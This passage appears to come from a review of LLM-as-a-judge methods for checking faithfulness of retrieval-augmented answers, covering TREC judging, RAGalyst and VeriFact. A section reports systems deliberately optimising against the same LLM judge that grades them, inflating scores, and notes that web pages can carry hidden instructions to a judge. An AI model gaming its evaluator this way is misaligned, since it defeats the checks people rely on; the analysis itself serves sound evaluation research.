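| Full support | 74% | 86% |
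| Partial support | 49% | 72% |
| No support | 40% | 52% |

Seeing the label may have helped assessors notice text they would otherwise have missed. It may also have anchored them, keeping their answers close to the first one they saw. Anchoring would fit the large increase for "partial support", since an unsure rater has little reason to overrule a plausible suggestion. But the two conditions used different topics, so easier topics could account for some of the rise. Even with the labels visible, assessors rejected 28% of those GPT-4o gave.

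A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence of anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label themes in quotes from community conversations. In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 quotes about health and vaccine decisions in New York. When crowdworkers saw no suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's. When other crowdworkers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed.

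The suggestions also raised GPT-4's average F1 score, from 0.47 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, even though GPT-4's labels had not changed. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 quotes to 19. The suggestions made the crowdworkers more confident but did not save them time.

The effect might be smaller for trained assessors checking whether a passage supports a sentence, because that judgment is less open to interpretation than identifying themes in a conversation. Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing experts. Until someone does, a study that shows clinicians the judge's verdict before they give their own should not present the result as independent agreement.

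Human raters can get a second opinion from a model without letting it influence their first judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' attributes in several languages, shows annotators the model's output only after they have made that judgement. A hospital could save each rater's first and revised labels, measure the LLM judge against the first, and use the revised ones to correct oversights.

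### Judge's Verdict: 54 judges and three raters

In October 2025, Han and colleagues tested far more judges on a different task. Three human raters and 54 LLM judges compared 1,994 answers with reference answers. The questions came from six datasets. One includes earnings transcripts and company filings, but none covers medicine or law. The human raters scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The LLM judges used the answer accuracy metric in Ragas, which prompts the model twice, swapping the order of the answer and the reference, and averages the two scores.

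The judges did not have to check the retrieved passages. The answering models wrote some answers without any documents, and these could still earn full marks if they matched the reference.

Each judge had to pass two tests. First, its scores needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human scores. This left 36 judges. For the second test, Han and colleagues averaged the judge's kappa with each of the three raters and calculated

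z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human,

where μ_human and σ_human are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of human raters. They call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Of the 27 judges that passed, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent.

| Judge | Correlation | Kappa | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | 1.45 | Pass |
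| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.862 | 0.790 | 0.31 | Pass |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.833 | 0.756 | −0.85 | Pass |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 | Fail |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.800 | 0.730 | −2.73 | Fail |

GPT-4o, which TREC used to judge support in 2024, fails, and GPT-OSS, which it used in 2025, passes. But their kappas differ by only 0.028, and GPT-4o would also pass if the limit were 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-OSS is the better judge, even for correctness.

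The main problem is that the standard deviation, σ_human, is calculated from only three numbers, because three raters form only three pairs. If these numbers were independent and normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about half to six times the estimate. They aren't independent, because each rater belongs to two of the pairs.

A judge can also pass the test because the human kappas vary more. Suppose the three human kappas are 0.77, 0.80 and 0.83. Their mean is 0.80 and their standard deviation is 0.024, so a judge with a kappa of 0.77 has a z-score of about −1.2 and fails. If the human kappas were 0.74, 0.80 and 0.86, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would double. The same judge, still with a kappa of 0.77, would then have a z-score of about −0.6 and pass.

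Some of the published values are hard to reconcile with the formula. Llama 3.1 405B has a positive z-score, although its kappa of 0.790 is below the stated human average of 0.801. The z-scores fit a human average closer to 0.78. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same kappa but very different z-scores. Han and colleagues explain that the human average varies with the LLM in the group, but their formula for that average uses only human ratings, so it should give the same value every time.

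Han and colleagues acknowledge that "super-consistent" judges may be more reliable than people or may be missing subtleties on which people reasonably disagree. Agreement alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Suppose each human rater judges 90% of yes-or-no items correctly, with independent mistakes. Two raters would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items, but a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%, so it could look less human than an ordinary judge.

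### Whether LLMs can replace assessors

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have argued for years about using LLMs to judge relevance, meaning whether a passage helps answer a question. Human judging is expensive. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) reports that assessing a typical TREC track takes six contractors two to four weeks. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) considered a range of ways to divide the judging between people and models.

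The organisers of TREC's 2024 RAG Track compared human assessors with UMBRELA, an LLM-based relevance judge, and found a Kendall correlation of 0.89 between the resulting rankings of retrieval systems. The questions were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers from an older test set. Having people help with the LLM's judgements did not seem to improve the correlation. These results make a strong case for automation when researchers only need to rank systems, since the LLM gives nearly the same ranking for less money and without weeks of human work.

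Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that the high correlation depends partly on weak systems that are easy to tell apart from the rest. Among the top 20 systems, the correlation fell to 0.51, and the LLM and human assessors ranked about 24% of pairs in opposite orders. Comparisons among top systems matter most when a researcher claims to have beaten the best existing system. The human assessors judged only 27 questions, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

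The 2025 results are more favorable to LLM judges. Upadhyay and colleagues used a group of models to judge relevance. In the published scores on one standard measure, the models and human raters disagreed on the order of 18 of the 190 pairs among the top 20 retrieval runs, for a Kendall correlation of about 0.8. Among the top 10, they disagreed on 11 of 45 pairs, although some of these runs were almost tied.

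Automatic judges did much worse on single passages. On a five-level relevance scale, the best one matched the assessors 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. The organisers' combined judge matched them 27% of the time. LLMs also tend to score relevance generously, as they did with support. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese retrieval dataset, their scores were higher than human ones.

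Clarke and Dietz also argue that human judgements are the standard by definition, because search systems exist to serve people and only people can decide what is useful to them. This argument is persuasive for relevance but less so for support. Whether a passage gives a dose of 5 mg does not depend on what the reader needs, and an assessor who overlooks the dose is wrong. For support, the best standard is probably a label that several careful people have checked.

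*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* raises a further objection that applies to both tasks. If one LLM's labels count as the truth, no system can score better than that LLM, and a better system loses points wherever it corrects one of the LLM's mistakes.

### When a system uses its own judge

An evaluation is circular when a system uses the judge that will later grade it, or a very similar one. The system can then choose output that the judge scores highly, so the score is no longer an independent check.

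Clarke and Dietz describe a deliberate attempt to exploit LLM judging at TREC 2024. A team collected passages from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o judge their relevance and ranked the passages mainly by LLM judgements. The resulting run came 5th in the automatic ranking but 28th in the human one.

They then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results before UMBRELA graded them. The correlation with the human ranking fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top 5. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, but between 0.68 and 0.72 when scored from human judgements. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) presents the same kind of simulation on the same TREC data, so it supports the analysis but is not an independent test.

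Reordering the results with UMBRELA also improved their scores from the human assessors. Developers therefore have a good reason to put a judge inside their systems, which can make the evaluation circular even if nobody intends to cheat. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) also found that LLM judges favour LLM-based rankers.

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, tested the problem on reports with citations, a setting closer to faithfulness evaluation. Their system, Crucible, writes candidate sentences from retrieved documents. In some versions, it runs each sentence through the judge's test of citation support or factual coverage and discards any that fail. In another, it receives the list of facts the judge checks for. They found that access to parts of the evaluation in advance could produce near-perfect scores.

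A hospital could easily create the same problem. Suppose a system writes 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported, and deletes every claim that its judge flags. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the system deletes 16 unsupported claims and 8 supported ones. Of the 76 claims left, 72 are supported, so true faithfulness rises from 0.80 to about 0.95. But if the hospital evaluates the remaining claims with the same judge, and its verdicts don't change, all 76 will pass and the measured faithfulness will be 1.00. The filter improves the answers, but it makes an evaluation by the same judge useless because the four remaining errors are the ones that judge missed.

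A judge may prefer text from its own model, and *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found one sign of this in RAG answers. Using a different model as the judge may reduce that preference, but it won't catch errors that both models miss. Clinicians need to label a sample of the filtered answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They should do so again after any change to the filter, because a judge that agreed with them on the old answers may disagree on the new ones.

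*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for repeating such comparisons as systems change. It runs LLM judges on new TREC answers before the human labels are public, then measures agreement on rankings and individual labels separately. It can also alter the source documents to test whether misleading text fools a judge. The 2026 round, TREC Auto-Judge, took entries in the autumn, and human assessments were due after that year's TREC conference.

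## RAGalyst: an agentic evaluation framework for specialised domains

TREC could compare LLM judges with people because it had real questions and trained assessors, which an engineering office that wants to search its bridge manuals usually lacks. In *RAGalyst* (November 2025), Gao, Pham and colleagues instead use language models to write the test questions and reference answers, discard the weak ones and grade the RAG system. They tested this framework on documents about military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering. They call it "human-aligned", and two of its scores correlate well with human labels, but those labels come from headlines, picture captions, forum posts and Wikipedia questions.

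### How the models write the test

RAGalyst splits the documents into overlapping chunks of up to 800 tokens and picks chunks at random. An LLM playing a user writes a question that the chunk should answer, and another playing a subject expert writes the reference answer. The framework then checks each item in three ways:

- **Answerability** is 1 if the chunk alone contains everything needed to answer the question, and 0 otherwise.
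- **Faithfulness** is the Ragas score for how well the chunk supports the answer.
- **Answer relevance**, also from Ragas, measures whether the answer addresses the question.

RAGalyst discards any item that misses the thresholds. One question that survived, from an army manual, asks what a reconnaissance team must do if it makes contact with the enemy. The reference answer, taken from the chunk, is that the team must return to the release point. The filtering is slow, so RAGalyst produces about 0.9 items a minute on a single thread, compared with 14.6 for Ragas's question generator.

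The RAG system being tested then answers the questions. An LLM judge compares each answer with the reference and scores its correctness from 0 to 1, and Ragas again scores faithfulness and relevance.

"Agentic" therefore fits RAGalyst's test writing better than its grading. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) counts a judge as agentic only if it performs a check, such as looking up evidence or verifying a particular point, and uses the result in its verdict. Giving a model a role name or calling it several times is not enough. RAGalyst's correctness judge takes two texts and returns a number, so it is an ordinary single-prompt judge. Ragas, which checks an answer claim by claim, fits the definition better.

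### Tuning the prompts

A hand-written judge prompt is unlikely to have the best wording, so Gao and colleagues used DSPy, a library that searches for better prompts automatically. The search needs labelled examples, and they used 500 for each score. They tried two optimisers, COPRO and MIPROv2, which generate new instructions, run the judge with them and keep the version whose scores best match the human labels. They also tried a simpler method that adds a few labelled examples to the prompt.

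The answer correctness labels came from STS-B, a collection of sentence pairs that people scored for similarity from 0 to 5. The researchers treated one sentence in each pair as the reference and the other as the answer. For answerability, they used SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set that includes unanswerable questions written to look answerable. They tested each version on 500 other items.

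| Method | Answer correctness | Answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.622 | – |
| Ragas, GPT-4o-mini | 0.836 | – |
| RAGalyst, GPT-4o-mini, untuned | 0.874 | 0.700 |
| Tuned with COPRO | 0.881 | 0.670 |
| Tuned with MIPROv2 | 0.887 | 0.669 |
| Tuned with MIPROv2, plus eight examples | 0.894 | – |
| Untuned, plus two examples | – | 0.632 |
| RAGalyst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, untuned | 0.805 | 0.752 |

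The figures are Spearman correlations with the human labels. Every attempt at tuning made the answerability judge worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on answerability, but Gao and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini for all later work because of its speed and cost, so the filter in use has a correlation of 0.700. If half the test questions were answerable and the judge passed half of them, this correlation would mean the judge was right about 85% of the time.

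Gao and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.05 for each correlation. By that measure, cosine similarity is clearly worse than the rest, but the untuned judge's lead over Ragas (0.038) and the further gain from tuning (0.020) are smaller than one standard error.

This is too pessimistic for two reasons. First, their formula, √[(1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)], gives the error of a transformed correlation (Fisher's z), not of ρ. Multiplying by 1 − ρ² approximately converts it to the error of ρ, which for the untuned judge is 0.053 × 0.236 ≈ 0.012. Second, all the methods scored the same 500 pairs. An unusually hard sample would lower every method's correlation together, so the gap between two methods varies less than either correlation alone.

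Even if the scores came from separate samples, the lead over Ragas would be about 1.9 standard errors and the gain from tuning about 1.2. Because the scores come from the same 500 pairs, the researchers could resample those pairs many times and count how often each difference disappears. The lead over Ragas would probably remain. The gain from tuning might too, but it is small, and the paper doesn't report whether the researchers chose the eight examples using the test items, which would inflate the result.

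### What "human-aligned" rests on

Similarity is a poor measure of correctness. In one of the eight examples in the tuned prompt, the answer "8 rockets" scores 0.7 against the reference "Ten rockets". In another, a headline saying a politician is "all set" to join a party scores 0.8, although the reference calls this only likely. These scores are reasonable for how alike the headlines are, but a bridge engineer would call an answer of eight bolts wrong if the manual specified ten. Tuning may have brought the judge's scores closer to those of the STS-B raters by making it more lenient towards the kind of errors that matter in engineering.

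Nobody with expertise in the three fields rated any of the answers. A few bridge engineers could score 200 of them, including some with altered numbers, and their ratings would be a better test of the judge than another thousand headlines.

The faithfulness score has been validated even less, since Gao and colleagues took it from Ragas without testing it against human labels. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* reports a small test of this kind, in which two annotators scored 50 answers to general-knowledge questions for faithfulness. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and above 0.77 with those from Ragas, which ran on GPT-5.1 and scored slightly higher on average than either annotator. With 50 items, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.86. The result is encouraging, but the test used a stronger judge model than RAGalyst's and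 much easier documents.

RAGalyst also uses GPT-5 to explain why answers lose marks for correctness. The most common reason, found in 71.3% of the 1,500 answers, was that the answer was too specific. This is largely a product of the test, because the reference answer comes from one chunk, while the RAG system reads ten and often adds detail from the others. An answer can therefore lose marks for including more detail than the reference. GPT-5 found invented facts in 6.1% of answers and factual contradictions in 3.9%.

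The researchers reviewed GPT-5's explanations for 30 answers, ten from each field, and agreed with all of them. This result is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. If 6.1% of answers contain invented facts, the sample would include only about two such answers, too few to tell whether GPT-5 detects them reliably. The researchers also read the explanations before making their own judgments, so anchoring may have raised the agreement.

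### Why expert questions score lower

Gao and colleagues compared their synthetic questions with COVID-QA, a set of 2,019 questions and answers that 15 biomedical specialists wrote from scientific articles.

| Source of the questions | Faithfulness | Answerability | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical specialists | 0.894 | 0.620 | 0.399 |
| RAGalyst | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.947 |
| Ragas's generator | 0.917 | 0.418 | 0.748 |

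The RAGalyst paper concludes that the framework's datasets outperform handcrafted ones. But RAGalyst discards items that score poorly on these three measures, so the remaining items will score well on them, while the specialists' questions were not filtered this way.

The scores for the specialists' questions are also hard to interpret. Under the answerability prompt, the judge must reject a question if answering it requires any inference, common sense or outside knowledge. A virologist's question about a paper may well require all three. The judge also makes mistakes, even on Wikipedia passages. Some of the 38% of questions it rejected may be flawed, but specialists would have to reread a sample to estimate how many.

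Human questions also differ from synthetic ones. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared the two for four document collections, two of them from a software company. In three of the four, the human questions were vaguer and less technical. RAG systems consistently scored lower on the human sets, which suggests that synthetic questions make the task look easier than it is.

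Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, found a larger gap with a chatbot for university students in Warsaw. They compared 1,851 synthetic questions with 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8 and were sometimes as short as "Timetable?". The right page was among the top five results for 82% to 90% of the synthetic questions, depending on the retriever, but for only 53% to 55% of the student questions that had a source page. Always returning the five most requested pages would have done just as well. The retriever that did best on synthetic questions had no advantage on real ones and was the slowest of the three.

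Almost half of the students' questions (49%) had no single source page, often because they needed live or personal information. RAGalyst's filter removes questions like these, but they are among the most important to test in a safety-critical field, because a system that can't find the answer should say so instead of inventing one.

Synthetic questions can still help a developer choose between systems. Van Elburg and colleagues found that synthetic questions ranked retriever settings much as human questions did. They did not reliably match the human questions' ranking of language models, and on some measures they reversed the order. These results are tentative, since each ranking had only four or five systems, but they are a reason to trust RAGalyst's comparison of retrieval settings more than its comparison of nine language models, whose correctness scores on bridge engineering all fell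 between 0.82 and 0.88.

### Whether models favour their own text

An LLM might do better on questions it wrote itself. To test this, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B each write 500 questions about military operations, then had each model answer all three sets. The averages below come from their published scores and give each model and each question set equal weight in both columns, so differences in model ability and question difficulty cancel out.

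| Score | Model's own questions | Other models' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Faithfulness | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| Answer relevance | 0.935 | 0.933 |

Only faithfulness shows a notable gap. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were both most faithful on their own questions, although Gao and colleagues mention only Gemini in the text. They conclude that there is little sign of bias, which seems fair.

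Self-preference usually means an LLM's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge, which is how *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines it. Gao and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so they could not measure this. Their main results are mildly reassuring, because GPT-4o-mini gave its own answers the lowest correctness scores of the nine models in all three fields, though a different judge might have scored them even lower.

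Choosing a more capable judge may not solve the problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and another model's was right. The more accurate a model was overall, the more often it preferred its own wrong answer in these cases. Having the judge reason at length before deciding made this less common.

### Do agentic judges agree with people better?

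An LLM judge that plans, searches or debates might catch errors that a single-prompt judge misses. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and much of it comes from tasks other than evaluating faithfulness.

You and colleagues collected results for five agentic judges and three ordinary ones on tests of picking the better of two responses. They found "no uniform agentic advantage". The best agentic judge, which can run code, scored 83.7% on one benchmark, against 73.9% for the best ordinary judge. On another it scored 66.7% against 67.7%, and the other four agentic judges scored between 45% and 52%, about the same as guessing. The judges used different models and training, so the method alone may not explain the differences. You and colleagues also note that these tests capture little of what a judge might gain by looking for evidence.

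He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made a cleaner comparison by running the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, alone and inside two multi-agent judges. The judges rated code summaries, commit messages (notes explaining a change to a program) and the readability of code. The judge whose agents negotiate a score came closer to the human ratings than the single model in six of nine comparisons, while the judge that combines several grading strategies did so in only four. Both needed more than ten rounds of model calls per item. The human ratings partly reflected taste, so an agent had little evidence to look up.

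Search should help more with facts, but a better prompt can provide much of the same benefit. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into one of each pair of long factual answers and asked judges to pick the better one. GPT-4o with a minimal prompt was right 63% of the time, and adding an agent with web search raised this to 81%. With a fuller prompt that told the model to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without tools and 80% with them. The agent's advantage was much larger on difficult programming problems, where running the code raised accuracy to 72%, from 38% with the fuller prompt alone. On one set of difficult maths problems, the fuller prompt alone beat every version with tools.

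*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for an agentic judge, which checked claims in long AI-written research reports. The verifier reads the whole report, searches for relevant papers, asks detailed questions about each one and searches again if the evidence is thin. It was 83.4% accurate with GPT-4.1. The best of four older fact-checking pipelines reached 58.5% with the same model, and the best general research agent reached 69.1%. About 59% of the claims were supported, so the older pipelines did no better than a judge that called every claim supported.

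The labels used in the comparison may favour Huang and colleagues' verifier, because experts revised them over several rounds after reading AI agents' verdicts, and in two of those rounds the agent was that verifier. There was good reason for the revisions, though. On hidden claims with known answers, the experts were only 60.8% accurate working alone, but 90.9% accurate after auditing the agents' evidence. The comparison also included no single-prompt judge, so it shows that one agentic method beat others but doesn't test whether agents beat a well-written prompt.

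Huang and colleagues' verifier also has a different task from a faithfulness judge. It must search the scientific literature to check whether the literature as a whole supports a claim, whereas a faithfulness judge already has the source. The most tested additional step for faithfulness judges is splitting an answer into claims, which helped some judges and hurt others in tests by Es and colleagues and by Tamber and colleagues.

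### Costs and new kinds of error

*When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) estimates that judging with several agents costs at least two to three times as much as using one LLM. Searching can cost far more. Huang and colleagues' verifier cost $1.16 per claim, so checking 1,000 answers with ten claims each would cost $11,600. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. When the researchers gave the general research agent a larger search budget, its cost rose from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim, but its accuracy fell slightly.

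Each extra step can also introduce errors. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that if a judge splits a claim badly, it can reach the wrong verdict even when it checks every part correctly. Suppose an answer says that a bridge's load limit was lowered because of corrosion. A judge might split this into "the load limit was lowered" and "the bridge has corrosion". An inspection report could support both parts and still give a different reason for the lower limit.

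Splitting responses into too few parts is also a risk. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a method that learned to divide responses into fewer than two parts on average. On one dataset, it recognised 93.69% of supported cases but only 8.02% of unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy was about 51%, barely better than guessing, yet it had a higher F1 score than the method the paper proposes.

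Tools bring further problems. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of their agent's mistakes. The agent had chosen the wrong tool in nine, and in 18 the judge was wrong both with and without tools. You and colleagues add that a judge can misread what it finds, that a group of agents can settle on a wrong answer, and that a web page can contain hidden instructions to the judge. An agent's list of searches and sources may also make a wrong verdict look well supported. Debate does not remove self-preference either, since *When AIs Judge AIs* cites evidence that a judge tends to favour arguments from its own model family.

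Faithfulness judges can also go wrong when they search outside the source. If a discharge summary lists a patient's warfarin dose as 5 mg and the record gives no dose, a web search may confirm that 5 mg is common, and the judge could then pass a claim that the record doesn't support. Searching only the source avoids this, and is most useful when the source is too long to read in one go, as with the hospital records searched by VeriFact, an agentic judge whose verdicts clinicians have checked.

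## VeriFact: checking hospital summaries against patient records

VeriFact checks text about a patient against the notes in that patient's health record. Researchers at Stanford built it for summaries that an LLM drafts and a clinician must approve, which is slow when the evidence is spread over dozens of notes. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) report that VeriFact agreed with clinicians on up to 92.7% of statements, while clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%. They suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this kind of checking. But the two percentages come from different kinds of statement, and a judge that read nothing might agree with clinicians about as often as VeriFact does.

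### From summary to verdict

The summaries are "brief hospital courses", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. VeriFact splits each one into sentences or into atomic claims, which are short statements that each make a single assertion. It splits the notes in the record in the same way and stores the results as a database of facts. For each statement it retrieves up to 50 facts, using a search by meaning, a search by shared words and a reranker. Llama 3.1 70B then reads the statement and the facts, and gives one of three labels:

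- **Supported** means that the record fully backs the statement.
- **Not supported** means that the record contradicts the statement or backs only part of it.
- **Not addressed** means that the record does not mention it.

In one LLM-written summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct, VeriFact marked 27 of 30 atomic claims "supported". The summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting him on a breathing tube, but the nursing notes gave a planned procedure, so VeriFact marked that claim "not supported". It marked the claim that he had been vomiting "not addressed".

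The judge is allowed to interpret the record as well as match its wording. In one example in its prompt, a scan showing a very weak heartbeat supports the claim that a patient has severe cardiac disease. Another example mistakenly describes an HbA1c (a blood sugar measure) of 6.8% as normal, although doctors can diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or higher.

VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians depended most on how many facts it retrieved. With other settings unchanged, agreement on LLM-written claims rose from 70.9% when it retrieved 5 facts to 88.8% when it retrieved 50. If the search misses the relevant note, the judge cannot confirm a true statement.

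The order of the retrieved facts made little difference on average, but it could change an individual verdict. One claim was that a patient's mental state had changed because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. In their notes, the doctors mainly blamed an infection. VeriFact marked the claim not supported when it listed the facts by relevance, but supported when it listed the same facts by date. For the second verdict, it cited a nurse's note that he had taken the Ambien, although the note did not say that the drug had caused anything.

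### 13,290 statements and 25 clinicians

The test set, VeriFact-BHC, covers 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Each patient has two summaries of the hospital course, one by the original clinician and one that Llama 3.1 70B wrote from the notes of the stay. Splitting the summaries into atomic claims gave 9,108 statements, and splitting them into sentences gave 4,182, for a total of 13,290.

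Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement. They searched the full set of notes themselves instead of reading the facts VeriFact had retrieved, and they did not know whether a person or an LLM had written the summary. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. The majority label became the reference. For 478 statements, all three clinicians chose different labels, so two more clinicians labelled these and settled any remaining disagreements in discussion with a third.

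This reference standard was built much more carefully than TREC's, which relied on a single assessor's label, and the clinicians could not anchor on the judge's answer. The study's main weaknesses are that all the clinicians were among its authors and that one Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them. When judging, the model could therefore repeat a misreading it had made when writing.

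### Like for like

VeriFact's 92.7% agreement is for sentences, while the 88.5% agreement between clinicians is for atomic claims. On LLM-written sentences, VeriFact's agreement was 92.7%, compared with 84.7% between clinicians. On LLM-written claims, the two were nearly equal, at 88.8% for VeriFact and 88.5% between clinicians.

Even these comparisons favour VeriFact, because the researchers compared it with the final label but compared the clinicians with one another. If two clinicians mark a claim supported and a third does not, two of the three clinicians match the majority, but only one of the three pairs agrees. The disagreement rate for a split vote like this is therefore twice as high between pairs as it is with the majority. Halving the clinicians' pairwise disagreement rate, with a small correction for three-way splits, gives a good estimate of how often the average clinician differed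 from the final label.

| Statements | Clinicians with one another | Average clinician with final label (estimate) | VeriFact with final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-written sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| LLM-written claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |
| Human-written sentences | 66.6% | 82% | 66.8% |
| Human-written claims | 73.3% | 86% | 64.9% |

The estimates somewhat overstate how well clinicians agree with the final label, since each clinician's vote helped decide it. If clinicians made mistakes independently, a fourth clinician of the same ability would match the majority on about 93% of LLM-written claims and 90% of LLM-written sentences. VeriFact would then do slightly better than that clinician on sentences and clearly worse on claims. On human-written claims, VeriFact's agreement with the final label is lower even than the agreement between pairs of clinicians.

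VeriFact's figures also come from the best of 72 combinations of settings, which the researchers compared on the same statements. This probably matters little, because all nine combinations that retrieved 50 facts from the whole record scored between 91.2% and 92.7% on LLM-written sentences.

### A judge that always answers "supported"

Percent agreement is a weak test here too, because most statements in an LLM-written summary are supported. The clinicians' own agreement shows roughly how common the "supported" label was. On LLM-written claims they agreed 88.5% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.88. Rearranging the formula for AC1 gives a chance agreement of

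pₑ = (pₒ − AC1) / (1 − AC1),

which is at most about 0.08 once rounding is allowed for. Chance agreement can be this low only if a single label accounts for about 91% or more of the total. The share cannot be above about 94%, because clinicians disagreed on 11.5% of claims and at least one label in each disagreement was something other than "supported".

A judge that always answered "supported" would therefore match a randomly chosen clinician on 91% to 94% of these claims, compared with 88.5% agreement between clinicians, even though it would miss every error. The judge would probably match the final label at least as often as it matched a single clinician, because a majority vote removes isolated objections, so it would probably beat VeriFact's 88.8%. For sentences, by the same calculation, 85% to 92% of labels are "supported", so VeriFact's 92.7% may be a small improvement on this judge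 or none at all.

The published figures also limit how closely VeriFact and the clinicians could have agreed on errors alone. If "not supported" and "not addressed" both count as errors, VeriFact differed from the clinicians' final label on 10.7% of LLM-written claims, or 107 per 1,000. Its AC1 implies that VeriFact and the clinicians together marked at most about 246 errors per 1,000 claims, counting a claim twice if both marked it. Only one side made 107 of those marks, so at most about 139 matched, and agreement on errors is at most 139 / 246 ≈ 0.57.

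This figure is also the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value (the share of a judge's warnings that are right), so at least one of the two must be 0.57 or lower. Either VeriFact misses at least 43% of the unsupported claims, or at least 43% of its warnings are false alarms. A clinician who reread only the flagged claims could not safely sign the summary if VeriFact missed that many, and would waste much of the effort if that many warnings were false.

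VeriFact is also poor at telling the two kinds of error apart. It tends to label statements "not supported" where clinicians choose "not addressed". With one of its best settings, it labelled no LLM-written sentences "not addressed", so its sensitivity for that label was zero. The distinction affects what a clinician does next, because a statement that contradicts the record usually needs correcting, while one the record never mentions may be invented or may be new information that belongs there.

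### Why clinicians agreed on only 34%

Clinicians agreed 34.0% of the time on LLM-written claims that at least one of them had marked "not supported", and 88.7% of the time on those that at least one had marked "supported". Much of this difference comes from selecting the claims this way.

Choosing claims with at least one "not supported" label removes every claim that all three clinicians considered supported, and those claims account for most of the agreement. Among the remaining claims, any two-to-one split has one agreeing pair out of three, or 33%, whether "not supported" was the minority or majority label. The average can differ from 33% only because of unanimous "not supported" labels, which raise it, or three-way splits, which lower it. Choosing claims with at least one "supported" label has almost no effect, because nearly all LLM-written claims have one.

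The 34% is still informative because it implies that when one clinician marked a statement not supported, the other two rarely both agreed. Across the whole dataset, at least one clinician gave that label to 3,402 statements, including all 478 three-way splits. With average agreement near 33%, only about 6% of the 3,402 can have received it from all three clinicians.

Some of these disagreements must be oversights, since a typical record had 25 notes of several hundred words each. Others probably arose because clinicians had different standards for full support. If a record shows that a patient received fluids and that kidney function later improved, one clinician might accept "kidney function improved with fluids" while another might want a note that explicitly links the two.

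VeriFact's weak agreement on errors is therefore partly a result of uncertain labels. If a claim was labelled "not supported" by two votes to one, a judge that accepted it agreed with a qualified clinician. Reporting sensitivity separately for unanimous and split decisions would be useful, because missing a unanimous error is much more worrying than missing a disputed one. Anyone with access to the dataset could do this, since it includes each clinician's label.

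### The drop on human-written summaries

VeriFact matched the final label on only 64.9% of human-written claims. Merging the two negative labels raises agreement to 79.2%, compared with 89.3% for LLM-written claims and 78.5% for human-written sentences.

The original clinicians knew things that were not in the database. MIMIC-III has notes from intensive care and reports on scans and heart tests, but not notes from ordinary wards or outpatient clinics, and clinicians don't write down every bedside conversation. Many true statements in the human-written summaries therefore have no support in the available record. Chung and colleagues warn that VeriFact's agreement could similarly fall towards 79% when a clinician edits an LLM's draft and adds facts that are not in the record.

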